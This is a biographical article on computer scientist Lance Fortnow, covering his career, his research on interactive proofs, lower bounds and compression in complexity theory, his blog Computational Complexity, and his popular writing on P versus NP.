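# Lance Fortnow: complexity theorist, blogger and computing dean

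## Fortnow's field, training and early career

Lance Fortnow is an American computer scientist who works on computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or other resources even the best algorithm needs to solve a problem. In 1990 he helped prove two central theorems about interactive proofs, protocols in which a prover with unlimited computing power convinces a fast, randomized verifier that a statement is true. Readers outside the specialty are more likely to know him for the blog Computational Complexity, which he founded in 2002, and his popular science book *The Golden Ticket* (2013). He chaired the School of Computer Science at Georgia Tech and was founding dean of computing at Illinois Institute of Technology, which laid him off in August 2026.

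Complexity theory matters outside mathematics because people depend on some problems being easy and others being hard. An airline wants a fast way to schedule its crews, and a bank needs its encryption to be hard to break. For many such problems, nobody can prove whether they are easy or hard. The best-known question of this kind is P versus NP, the starting point for much of Fortnow's work.

### The P versus NP question

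Fortnow opened his explanation of the subject in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022), a survey article for the magazine Communications of the ACM, by asking whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a Facebook engineer who can see every friendship on the network has to check 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do in well under a second. Without a list, the engineer can't feasibly try every group, because even among 1,000 users the number of possible groups of 300 is 264 digits long. The engineer might start from small circles of friends and merge them, but nobody knows a method that does significantly better than trying all the groups, and nobody has proved that no such method exists.

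P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³, rather than growing like 2ⁿ, which doubles with every extra symbol. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. In the Facebook puzzle, the evidence is the list of names. The definition requires no such evidence when the answer is no, and it is hard to see what short document could prove that no such group exists. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time," after an imagined machine that always guesses the best answer.

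Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that solves a problem can check an answer by solving the problem again. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem in NP is also in P.

The general problem, which theorists call Clique, takes the size of the group as part of the input. If the size is fixed at 300, brute force over n users takes at most about n³⁰⁰ steps, which is technically polynomial but impractical.

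A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions can still have an efficient algorithm. In a Northwestern University news item, Fortnow gave the example of a teacher who must pair up 40 students, knowing which are compatible. There are more than 300 billion trillion ways to pair them, but in 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds found an efficient algorithm that avoids checking them all. A proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out any comparable shortcut for Clique, including those nobody has imagined.

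Clique is also NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP efficiently reduces to it. A fast procedure can translate any instance of the other problem into a question about groups of mutual friends that has the same answer. A fast algorithm for Clique would therefore yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. If P and NP differ, no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

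Stephen Cook presented the first such result on May 4, 1971, in Shaker Heights, Ohio, at STOC, one of the two leading general conferences in theoretical computer science. His result concerned Satisfiability, the problem of determining whether some choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. Fortnow estimates that researchers now know of tens to hundreds of thousands of NP-complete problems, including coloring a map with three colors so that no neighboring countries match. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer to P versus NP. Fortnow still treated the question as open in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026).

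### Cornell, Berkeley and MIT

Fortnow came to theory from programming. In the summer of 1981, before starting at Cornell University, he and a high school friend, Chris Eisnaugle, wrote arcade-style games on Eisnaugle's Apple II. Over the following winter break they wrote Ribbit, an imitation of Frogger, which nobody had yet released for the Apple. A local computer store sold 1,200 copies before Sierra Online, which had bought the personal computer rights to Frogger, sent a cease-and-desist order. Fortnow made about $2,000. Pirated copies spread more widely than legal ones. Fortnow told the story in a 2005 blog post, *The Story of Ribbit*, and Georgia Tech's library now has the software and an oral history.

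Fortnow spent most of his Cornell years on a larger project, a new email system. Steve Worona, who taught a course on computer structure and worked for the university's computer services, hired him to build it from scratch in IBM 370 assembly language, the low-level code of the university's mainframe. As Fortnow recalled in *Creating an Email System at Cornell* (2011), he worked on the user interface, the message database and the links to other mail servers for nearly three years. Cornell was then a gateway between two early networks, BITNET, which moved whole files, and ARPANET, which worked a line at a time, so the program had to translate between them. The test site was the building that housed the president and the provost, so the program had to have few bugs. Cornell replaced the system with a commercial product as soon as Fortnow left.

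When Fortnow said he planned to study theory, Worona asked whether he really wanted to spend his life "shaving log n factors off algorithms." Fortnow said yes. By his account, he never did that work because he went into complexity, where the aim is usually to understand what no algorithm can do.

In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), Fortnow answered a reader who asked whether a student should approach the limits of computing through code or through mathematics. He wrote that the slow machines of the early 1980s forced programmers to optimize, and that some problems were still out of reach. He credited those experiences with giving him a feel for good algorithms and their limits, but added that many colleagues came from mathematics with little programming and did fine. His own record at Cornell leans toward mathematics. He earned a BA in computer science and mathematics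 in May 1985, and his CV lists summa cum laude in mathematics, cum laude in computer science, and the Kieval Prize for the best graduating mathematics major.

Fortnow spent a year in graduate school at Berkeley between Cornell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, though his CV omits it. In a 2015 post, *Simons and Berkeley*, he described that year, thirty years earlier, as "not-so-happy" without saying why.

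When Fortnow entered the field, many researchers believed that circuit complexity would soon settle P versus NP, he wrote in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (2009). Circuit complexity studies how large a network of simple logic gates must be to perform a computation. Researchers hoped to show that NP-complete problems need networks too large for any fast algorithm. Michael Sipser, who became Fortnow's doctoral adviser at MIT, had started this line of research. With Merrick Furst and James Saxe, Sipser had shown that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. Fortnow described this work in a 2014 post on Computational Complexity announcing a symposium in Sipser's honor, and listed advances on interactive proofs among Sipser's other contributions.

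Fortnow's thesis, *Complexity Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems*, followed the second of these interests and earned him a PhD in applied mathematics in June 1989. The choice looks fortunate in hindsight, since the circuit approach stalled while interactive proofs soon produced some of the field's most surprising theorems.

### Chicago, Amsterdam and NEC

In July 1989 Fortnow became an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, where he soon found new collaborators. At MIT he had published alone or with Sipser. He had three papers at the 1990 meeting of FOCS, the other leading general conference in theoretical computer science, and his coauthors included László Babai, a senior Chicago theorist, and Carsten Lund, a doctoral student. Two of the papers contain the theorems on interactive proofs.

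Fortnow's CV lists nine doctoral students, seven of them at Chicago. Lund, advised by Babai and Fortnow, finished in March 1991, less than two years after Fortnow arrived. Lund later shared the Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science, for work on proofs that a verifier can check by reading only a few symbols. Dieter van Melkebeek, who finished in 1999, won the Doctoral Dissertation Award of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Rahul Santhanam finished in 2005 and became one of Fortnow's most frequent coauthors. Joshua Grochow received his doctorate from Chicago in 2012, more than four years after Fortnow left the university.

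The National Science Foundation named Fortnow a Presidential Faculty Fellow in 1992, and Chicago promoted him to associate professor in 1994. A Fulbright award then paid for a stay in the Netherlands. The CV dates it 1996, and Fortnow's *Biography* gives 1996–97, with a year's visit to CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, and to the University of Amsterdam. The visit seems to have deepened a partnership that already existed. Fortnow had written one conference paper with Harry Buhrman, a complexity theorist at CWI, before going. From 1997 through 2000 they published seven more, on topics such as how much a second question to an NP oracle adds to the first. (An oracle is an imagined device that answers one kind of question in a single step.)

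In September 1999 Fortnow left Chicago for the NEC Research Institute, an industrial laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, where he stayed four years. His publications covered a wider range of subjects in this period, including two papers on genomes, one of them about closing the gaps left when a laboratory sequences DNA in fragments. With Ronitt Rubinfeld and others, he also studied how to tell from samples whether two unknown probability distributions are close or far apart, using far fewer samples than there are possible outcomes. It is hard to judge from a list of papers how much the laboratory caused this change. He continued to work on complexity at NEC and also started his blog there.

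He returned to Chicago as a full professor in September 2003 and stayed until the end of 2007. The ACM elected him a Fellow in 2007. Fortnow attributes the honor to his work on interactive proofs and on lower bounds for Satisfiability, which show that no algorithm can solve that problem using both very little time and very little memory. In February 2007 he also became an adjunct professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a small graduate institute for computer science. He had led its local academic advisory committee since 2006. He kept the adjunct post until August 2018, changing employers twice in that time.

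### The turn toward economics

Fortnow's interest in economics predates his move in January 2008 to Northwestern University, where he also held a courtesy professorship at its business school, the Kellogg School of Management. In 1994 he and Duke Whang published a study of repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best jointly by cooperating but each has a reason to defect. Standard game theory lets the players use any strategy. Fortnow and Whang limited them to strategies that a computer with bounded resources could carry out, and asked how to play well under that limit.

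Fortnow began working on prediction markets in 2003, at the end of his time at NEC. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, so a contract's price serves as a forecast of the event's probability. With David Pennock and others, Fortnow studied markets in combinations of events, where the number of possible outcomes grows very quickly. A ten-horse race, for example, has 3,628,800 possible finishing orders. In 2008 Fortnow, Pennock and three coauthors showed that, for some markets of this kind, computing the prices set by a standard automated market maker is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem, which itself requires only deciding whether a solution exists. The economists' pricing rule was sound in theory, but no known algorithm could compute its prices efficiently for every such market.

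At Northwestern, Fortnow worked on problems that connect computational complexity with economics and game theory. He and Rakesh Vohra, a Kellogg economist, published "The Complexity of Forecast Testing" in Econometrica in 2009. Earlier theory had shown that a charlatan who knows nothing about the future can, by choosing forecasts cleverly, pass any test that a true expert can pass. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that a charlatan can reliably pass only by solving problems believed to be computationally infeasible. In 2010, Fortnow and Santhanam considered a game in which Alice names a large number and Bob wins by factoring it. In classical game theory, Bob always wins, because a perfectly rational player would know the factors. When Fortnow and Santhanam reduced each player's payoff according to the time spent computing, Alice could win, provided factoring is as hard as people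 think.

These results use complexity theory to correct assumptions in economics, and Fortnow lectured on this subject for years under the title "Bounding Rationality by Computational Complexity." He was also general chair of the ACM's electronic commerce conference in 2008.

Days before leaving Northwestern, Fortnow wrote in his post *Transitions* (2012) that he was proud of the group he had helped build there between computer science and economic theory, with Jason Hartline and Nicole Immorlica, and of its ties to the Kellogg economists. He wrote that he had been thinking about a leadership role at that point in his career when Georgia Tech called, and he gave no complaint as a reason for leaving. He became a department chair at Georgia Tech on July 1, 2012.

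## Research on interactive proofs and the limits of computation

Only yes answers to NP problems are guaranteed to have checkable evidence. The reversed questions, such as whether a network has no group of 300 mutual friends or whether a map has no valid coloring with three colors, form the class co-NP. Fortnow's best-known work shows how an untrusted expert can convince someone of such a negative statement by answering questions about it.

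### Interactive proofs and the thesis

Fortnow began his thesis, *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), with a fable. Victor, a venture capitalist, climbs a Himalayan mountain to question an all-knowing guru whose answers he must not trust. He learns a good deal by checking each answer. Then he starts choosing his questions by flipping coins, which even the guru can't predict, and wonders what more he can learn.

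In the formal model, Victor is the verifier, limited to polynomial time, and the guru is the all-powerful prover. They exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects. In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) set two conditions. If the statement is true, the prover must be able to make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3 (completeness). If it is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3 (soundness). Repeating the protocol and taking the majority result makes the chance of error as small as desired. The class of problems with such protocols is called IP.

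The verifier's coin flips are essential because without them the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation. The verifier could then check it like any other NP evidence.

Fortnow illustrated the model with a protocol by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson. The prover tries to show that two networks differ, meaning that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from labels, the shuffled copy contains no information about the choice, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twice in a row is 1/4, below the limit of 1/3.

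One chapter of the thesis, which Fortnow also published as *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge*, concerns proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A proof has this property if the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the conversation without the prover. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had shown that every NP problem has a zero-knowledge proof if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Their proofs hide other information only from a verifier with limited computing power, while perfect zero-knowledge proofs hide it from any verifier.

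Fortnow proved that if a problem has a perfect zero-knowledge proof, then the same problem with its yes and no answers swapped has an interactive proof with a single round of messages. Together with a theorem of Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos, this implies that no NP-complete problem has a perfect zero-knowledge proof unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, and each new level allows an NP machine to consult an oracle for the level below. Theorists generally believe that the levels never stop growing, so showing that something would collapse the hierarchy is strong evidence, though not proof, that it is impossible.

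### An oracle against co-NP

The protocol for networks depends on a special feature of that problem. A protocol for every co-NP problem looked out of reach, partly because Fortnow and Sipser had built an oracle relative to which some co-NP problem has no interactive proof ("Are There Interactive Protocols for co-NP Languages?", 1988).

"Relative to an oracle" means that every machine under discussion, including the prover and the verifier, can query the same oracle. Most proofs in complexity theory have one machine simulate another step by step, and they remain valid if some of the steps are oracle queries. Theorists say that such proofs relativize. If a statement fails relative to even one oracle, no relativizing proof can establish it. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay used this idea in 1975 to show why P versus NP is hard. They found one oracle that makes the two classes equal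 and another that makes them different, so a relativizing proof can't settle the question.

An oracle can make interactive proofs fail by hiding a single string where the verifier is unlikely to look. The problem to be proved is whether the oracle answers no on all 2ⁿ strings of n bits, which is a co-NP question because one yes answer refutes the claim. Suppose the oracle does answer no everywhere and a prover can convince the verifier of it. The verifier has time to ask about only a tiny fraction of the strings, so it almost never asks about some particular string. If the oracle's answer on that string is changed to yes, the claim becomes false, but the same prover, sending the same replies, still convinces the verifier nearly as often, so the proof system is not sound. Repeating this argument at a different length for each possible verifier gives an oracle for which no verifier works.

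Fortnow and Sipser went further and conjectured that some co-NP problems have no interactive proof even without an oracle, as Fortnow recalled in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*. Babai admitted in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that he had also found this plausible. With John Rompel, Fortnow and Sipser had also noticed that their oracle rules out general protocols with several provers, so adding provers did not seem likely to help.

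### The e-mails of 1989

According to Babai's account, written in April 1990, the reversal began on November 27, 1989, when Noam Nisan e-mailed a few colleagues that the permanent had an interactive proof with multiple provers. The permanent is a number computed from a square table, or matrix. If the rows stand for girls, the columns for boys, and a 1 marks each compatible pair, the permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone off. Finding one such pairing is easy, but counting them all is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. This follows from a theorem of Leslie Valiant and another that Seinosuke Toda had proved only months earlier.

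The oracle ruled out any relativizing proof of Nisan's result, but his proof did not relativize. The same oracle had been the main evidence against protocols with one prover, so perhaps one prover was enough too. Babai credits Fortnow's "insistent inquiry" with turning this "maybe" into a theorem. Fortnow, Lund and their Chicago colleague Howard Karloff analyzed Nisan's proof, added their own ideas, and had a single-prover protocol on December 11. Fortnow e-mailed it to about three dozen researchers two days later, with Nisan as the fourth author. The protocol gives an interactive proof for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including every problem in co-NP.

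The central step of the protocol merges two claims into one. Suppose the prover has stated the permanents of two n × n matrices, A and B, and at least one of the values is false. The verifier considers the matrix (1 − z)A + zB, which equals A at z = 0 and B at z = 1. Its permanent is a polynomial in z of degree at most n. The verifier asks for this polynomial, checks it against the two stated values, and picks a random z. A prover who has lied about A or B must send a false polynomial to pass the check, and two different polynomials of degree at most n can agree at no more than n values of z. If the range of numbers to choose from is large enough, the verifier almost certainly picks a z where the false polynomial differs from the true one, which leaves the prover with a false claim about a single matrix. Further rounds reduce the claim to smaller matrices, until the verifier can check a 1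 × 1 matrix directly.

### Arithmetization and the sum-check protocol

Babai and Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, soon found a version that avoids permanents. It turns a logical formula into a polynomial, a step called arithmetization. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes the product ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). On inputs of 0 and 1, the polynomial has the same value as the formula, so adding up its values over all such inputs counts the choices of true and false that satisfy the formula. To show that a formula has no satisfying choice, the prover has to convince the verifier that this sum is 0.

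With 100 variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far too many for the verifier to add. The sum-check protocol lets the verifier test a claimed total in 100 short rounds. A polynomial with two variables shows how it works. Let g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 1, with all arithmetic modulo the prime 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 is kept. The values of g at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the true sum is 8.

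An honest prover claims that the sum is 8 and sends the polynomial 4x + 2, which is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 6, add up to 8. The verifier then picks a random value, say x = 5, where the polynomial equals 22. The new claim is that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 22. To support it, the prover sends 10y + 6, which is g(5, y), and the verifier checks that 6 + 16 = 22. The verifier then picks y = 3, where this polynomial equals 36. No sum is left, so the verifier computes g(5, 3) = 30 + 5 + 1 = 36 from the original formula and accepts because the values match.

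Suppose instead that the prover claims 9. The correct polynomial, 4x + 2, would fail the first check, so the prover sends 5x + 2, which passes because 2 + 7 = 9. The two polynomials agree only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 0, which has probability 1/101, the prover is left with a true claim and can answer honestly from then on. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend the value 27 instead of the correct 22. The next polynomial must again be false. For example, 15y + 6 passes the check because 6 + 21 = 27, but it agrees with the correct polynomial, 10y + 6, only at y = 0. If the verifier then picks y = 3, the prover's polynomial gives 51, but the verifier computes g(5, 3) = 36 and rejects.

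The prover needs a lucky draw in one of two rounds, each with probability at most 1/101, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, gives a general bound of dm/N on this probability, where m is the number of variables, d is the maximum degree in each variable, and N is the number of values the verifier can choose from. A larger prime makes the bound as small as the verifier wants. The verifier must choose each value after the prover sends its polynomial, because a prover who knew that x = 5 was coming could choose a false polynomial that is correct at 5.

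### From co-NP to PSPACE

Babai estimated that at least a dozen people began racing to extend the December 13 result. Shamir won on December 26 with an e-mail headed "IP=PSPACE." PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists already knew that every problem in IP is in PSPACE. Shamir proved the converse, which showed that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE.

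PSPACE problems correspond to formulas with alternating phrases, such as "for every x there is a y such that." Arithmetization turns each "for every" into a product, which doubles the degree of the polynomial, so after many of them the polynomial is too long to send. Shamir repeatedly renamed the variables so that none passes through more than two of these products. The rest of the proof is the Chicago protocol with small changes. Babai remarked that each step toward the final theorem had been small, and asked whom posterity would credit. IP = PSPACE is usually credited to Shamir, but Nisan, Lund, Fortnow and Karloff developed the technique that overcame the oracle barrier.

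The oracle of 1988 was no obstacle because the last step of the sum-check protocol relies on a formula for g. The verifier evaluates g at (5, 3) by substituting those numbers into the formula, although x and y started out as true-or-false variables. An oracle answers queries only about strings of 0s and 1s, so if a formula includes a call to an arbitrary oracle, the verifier has no expression for that call in which to substitute a 5. The oracle's answers do determine a polynomial, but computing one of its values may require exponentially many queries.

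Fortnow supported this explanation by proving that IP = PSPACE holds relative to every oracle that also answers questions about its own extension to a polynomial. Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani had proposed a rival explanation, based on the fact that a verifier can check an NP computation by looking at small pieces of it. Fortnow answered that this property relativizes once machines have a reasonable way to consult the oracle. He warned that other theorists might disagree.

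Lund and colleagues believed their theorem was the first to contradict a previously published oracle result. Earlier exceptions existed, but Fortnow attributed most of them to models that gave machines poor access to the oracle. The theorem also damaged the random oracle hypothesis, a broader conjecture that whatever holds relative to almost every randomly chosen oracle also holds without one. Stuart Kurtz had already refuted the original formulation of the hypothesis in 1983. As Goldreich (2003) summarized it, a group of seven theorists then showed that co-NP lacks general interactive proofs even relative to a random oracle, which makes the December 1989 theorem a dramatic counterexample to the hypothesis.

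The new methods did not resolve P versus NP. A few years later, Fortnow noted that they had not yet led to other theorems about complexity classes outside interactive proofs.

### A second prover and checkable proofs

On January 17, 1990, seven weeks after Nisan's first e-mail, Babai, Fortnow and Lund circulated a twenty-page manuscript proving that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems with interactive proofs in which several provers who cannot communicate with one another answer a single verifier. Two provers are always enough. NEXP is like NP, but the evidence for a yes answer may be exponentially long.

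A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions that came before. A second prover, questioned separately, lets the verifier detect this. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one at random and asks the second prover the same thing. If the first prover has been adapting its answers, the two provers' answers will sometimes differ. When the verifier asks at most nᶜ questions, it catches an inconsistency with probability at least 1/nᶜ, and repeating the procedure nᶜ⁺¹ times reduces the chance of missing it to less than e⁻ⁿ. The provers must therefore answer as if they had fixed all their answers before the questioning began.

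That book can be exponentially long. For a NEXP problem, it contains a satisfying assignment for a formula with exponentially many variables, extended to a polynomial so that sum-check applies. But a book written to fool the verifier might not contain such a polynomial. The hardest part of the proof is the test for this. The verifier samples points along random lines in the table of values and checks that the values there fit a straight line. Babai and colleagues showed that a table that usually passes must be close to a polynomial of the right form, which is enough for the rest of the protocol to work.

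This theorem implies that some provably intractable problems have proofs that a fast verifier can check, because NEXP is known to contain problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. IP = PSPACE has the same implication only if P ≠ PSPACE, which remains unproved.

In a probabilistically checkable proof, the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen places in a written proof. Theorists next scaled the NEXP result down to NP. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed how to check ordinary computations very quickly with such proofs. In 1992 Arora, Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Szegedy, building on work by Arora and Shmuel Safra, proved what is now called the PCP theorem. Under this theorem, every NP problem has proofs that a verifier can check by flipping a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of the input's length and reading a constant number of bits, however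 long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true statement, and accepts any supposed proof of a false one with probability at most 1/2.

The theorem implies that, for many optimization problems, even finding a solution close to the best one is infeasible unless P equals NP. Research on such approximations continued for decades. OpenAI's 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Gasarch (2026) discussed in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, concerns their exact limits.

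Both Chicago papers appeared at FOCS in 1990 and received its Test of Time award in 2020. In *Some Problems Have No Solutions*, Moffitt quoted Fortnow's explanation of them for a general audience. To explain the first, Fortnow described a powerful being, Hera, who answers random questions from a mortal, Harry, to convince him that a map has no three-coloring. In his explanation of the second, Harry checks a few random places in a book far too big for him to read.

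### Time, memory and Satisfiability

Fortnow's later work on lower bounds addresses P versus NP more directly, though it is far from settling the question. Nobody has proved that Satisfiability can't be solved in time proportional to the input length n. In 1997 Fortnow ruled out algorithms for it that are fast and also use little memory. He published a stronger result in 2005 with Richard Lipton, Dieter van Melkebeek and Anastasios Viglas. They showed that no algorithm on a random-access machine can solve Satisfiability in nᶜ steps, with c less than the golden ratio (about 1.618), while using memory that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

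The proof assumes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. A computation that uses little memory is easy to cut into blocks, because a short note can record the machine's whole state at each cut. One can guess all the notes and then check only that every block leads from one note to the next. This saves time but adds a "for every" to the description of the problem. The assumed algorithm for Satisfiability then removes that phrase while adding a modest amount of time. Alternating the two steps eventually gives a faster computation than known theorems allow.

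Ryan Williams raised the exponent to about 1.732 and then, in 2008, to 2cos(π/7), about 1.8019. Williams and Sam Buss later proved that no combination of these two moves can prove a larger exponent. *Push the SAT time-space lower bound*, an entry in an online catalog of open problems, still listed 1.8019 as the record on August 10, 2026.

That October, the AI company Anthropic published an algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of Satisfiability, that runs in 2^o(n) time. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow such algorithms must be, and prompted the paper *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). The result concerns time alone and does not improve or contradict the time-space bound. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, for example, would be much faster than one that takes 2ⁿ but still far slower than one that takes n².

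### Problems that cannot be compressed

With Rahul Santhanam, Fortnow studied whether one can shrink a hard problem without solving it. Suppose someone has a long list of formulas, each at most n symbols long, and wants to know whether at least one is satisfiable. It would be useful to replace the list with a single short question that has the same answer, and solve that later. Fortnow and Santhanam proved that no polynomial-time procedure can always produce such a question with length polynomial in n, however many formulas are on the list, unless NP is contained in coNP/poly, which would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse.

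Their argument returns to the problem of finding evidence for a no answer. If the procedure existed, it could be run on lists made up only of unsatisfiable formulas. Long enough lists vastly outnumber the short outputs, so a great many lists must shrink to the same output. A counting argument shows that, for some output, these lists together contain at least about half of all unsatisfiable formulas of length n. A few such outputs, recorded once for each n, are enough to cover all of them. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, it would then be enough to give a list that contains it and that the procedure shrinks to one of the recorded outputs. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short certificate, which theorists believe is impossible.

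The theorem was immediately useful in parameterized complexity, which studies problems that are hard in general but manageable when some feature of the input is small. Researchers in the area try to reduce an input to a "kernel" whose size depends only on that feature. Hans Bodlaender, Rodney Downey, Michael Fellows and Danny Hermelin had shown that many problems have no small kernel if the kind of compression described above is impossible, and Fortnow and Santhanam's theorem gave evidence that it is. The two papers shared the 2014 Nerode Prize for work in the area.

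*Kernelization Bounds for Constrained Coloring* (2026) relies on a later, more precise theorem by Holger Dell and van Melkebeek. It concerns formulas with n variables and exactly k variables in each clause, where k is at least 3. Under the same condition on NP, no procedure can compress such formulas to size O(nᵏ⁻ᵋ) for any ε > 0. This bound is nearly the best possible, since such a formula has at most on the order of nᵏ different clauses.

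No AI-produced proof appears to have strengthened the Fortnow–Santhanam theorem so far, and researchers still use the approach the theorem made possible. *Eccentricity Shortest Path* (October 2026) combines many formulas into one routing problem that has a solution exactly when at least one formula is satisfiable. The combined problem's parameter stays small, so a small kernel would compress the whole list of formulas.

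## The blog, the book and Fortnow's views on AI

### Computational Complexity

Fortnow started the blog Computational Complexity on August 22, 2002, while he was at NEC. The next day he posted news from the field and a question from the cryptographer Joe Kilian. Researchers had just found a fast way to test whether a number is prime without using randomness, and Kilian asked whether the study of randomized algorithms would have developed as well if someone had found the test in the 1970s. Richard Lipton, a Georgia Tech colleague, told this story in *Ten Years of Blog Complexity* (2012) and put the blog's average at almost 200 posts a year.

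Some of Fortnow's series have run for a long time. Foundations of Complexity, a course in numbered lessons, had reached lesson 19 by June 2003. In Favorite Theorems he picks results he admires, and he posted a complete list in December 2024. Every fall he predicts the job market for theorists. In 2024 he reasoned that weak hiring by technology companies would lead to fewer computer science majors and then to fewer faculty jobs. In *Fall Jobs Post 2026* he reported that enrollment was falling but that quite a few departments were advertising several positions. He guessed that new AI programs were the reason.

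Fortnow stopped blogging for a time in 2007. On March 25, after 958 posts, he announced in *The End* (2007) that he was retiring because he would rather finish on his own terms than let the blog peter out. Several readers hoped it was an early April Fools' joke. A student at a university with little theory research wrote that the blog had explained how the research community works. Fortnow replied that he felt he had attended his own funeral.

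Bill Gasarch, a complexity theorist at the University of Maryland, took over the blog within days. Gasarch (2007) listed one advantage, that the blog would survive, and two drawbacks, fewer posts and "far more capital letters." Fortnow was posting again by December 21, 2007 (Fortnow 2007), at first to fill in while Gasarch was on vacation and later as a regular author. Lipton called the gap a "brief hiatus," though Fortnow had meant to leave for good.

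The two still share the blog. Fortnow usually posts in the middle of the week and Gasarch on Sundays or Mondays. Fortnow tends to write short essays that end in an opinion, while Gasarch prefers numbered lists, dialogues and jokes. Gasarch's *A More Impressive Use of AI than Proving the Unique Game Conjecture* (2026) uses as its example a comic song that seems to be performed by dead *Star Trek* actors. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he published a two-year-old draft about why theorists believed certain problems had no faster algorithms, with the comment "It's dated, but that's the point."

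### The 2009 survey and *The Golden Ticket*

Fortnow's survey "The Status of the P versus NP Problem" appeared in Communications of the ACM in September 2009. It covers the failed attempts to prove that P and NP differ and the ways people cope with hard problems, such as settling for approximate solutions.

*The Golden Ticket* (2013) explains the same question to readers with no technical training. The title comes from a contest in which a candy maker hides a few golden tickets among a huge number of chocolate bars, and finding one seems to require unwrapping bar after bar. One chapter describes a hypothetical world where P equals NP and a computer can find any such ticket quickly.

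Fortnow also tried this kind of fiction in a piece for the Daily Dot, *The equation that would change the Internet and solve the world*. The narrator is a computer program writing in April 2023, some years after someone discovered a fast algorithm for NP problems. It can produce the article in seconds and translate it into 127 languages. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a date Fortnow (2025) marked as "AI day." A program that could write such an article was thus available a few months before the story is set, although P versus NP was still open.

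### Optiland

In December 2020, Fortnow gave the name Optiland to a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP but where cryptography still works. He started from five possible worlds that the theorist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, including Algorithmica, where P equals NP or something close to it holds; Heuristica, where NP problems have hard cases but are easy on average; and Cryptomania, where strangers can exchange secret messages over open channels.

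If P equaled NP, a computer could learn from data by finding the smallest program that fits it, and translation and image recognition would become nearly perfect. Fortnow pointed out that phones could already recognize faces and translate speech. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicted the shapes of proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. Researchers had found the shortest tour of nearly 50,000 British pubs, although finding shortest tours is NP-hard. Yet attackers rarely got into computers by breaking the cryptography.

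Readers suggested two reasons why the same tools might solve the pub tour problem but not factoring. A tour that is almost the shortest is still useful, but an almost correct factorization is worthless. Cryptographers also choose numbers because they are hard to factor, while nobody placed the pubs to make the tour difficult.

In a 2024 post, Fortnow acknowledged a gap in the theory. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, so no world can be both Heuristica and Cryptomania. Optiland must be a different kind of world, where the problems people actually meet are easy even though typical random ones may not be. He suggested calling such a world Practica but had no mathematical definition of it. One reader objected that researchers publish the successes of programs that solve Satisfiability and rarely the failures, which would make the world look more like Optiland than it is.

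In the 2022 article "Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible," Fortnow extended the argument and added that the difficulty of NP problems is useful. He compared it to friction, without which movement would be hard to control. Reviewing the article in *Make A Trillion Dollars* (2021), Lipton wrote that he and his coauthor Ken Regan, as theorists, wanted to know how close anyone was to resolving P vs. NP, but he saw no hint of an answer. He noted that the later sections, where a review article would normally reach its main point, were about ways to profit without resolving the problem.

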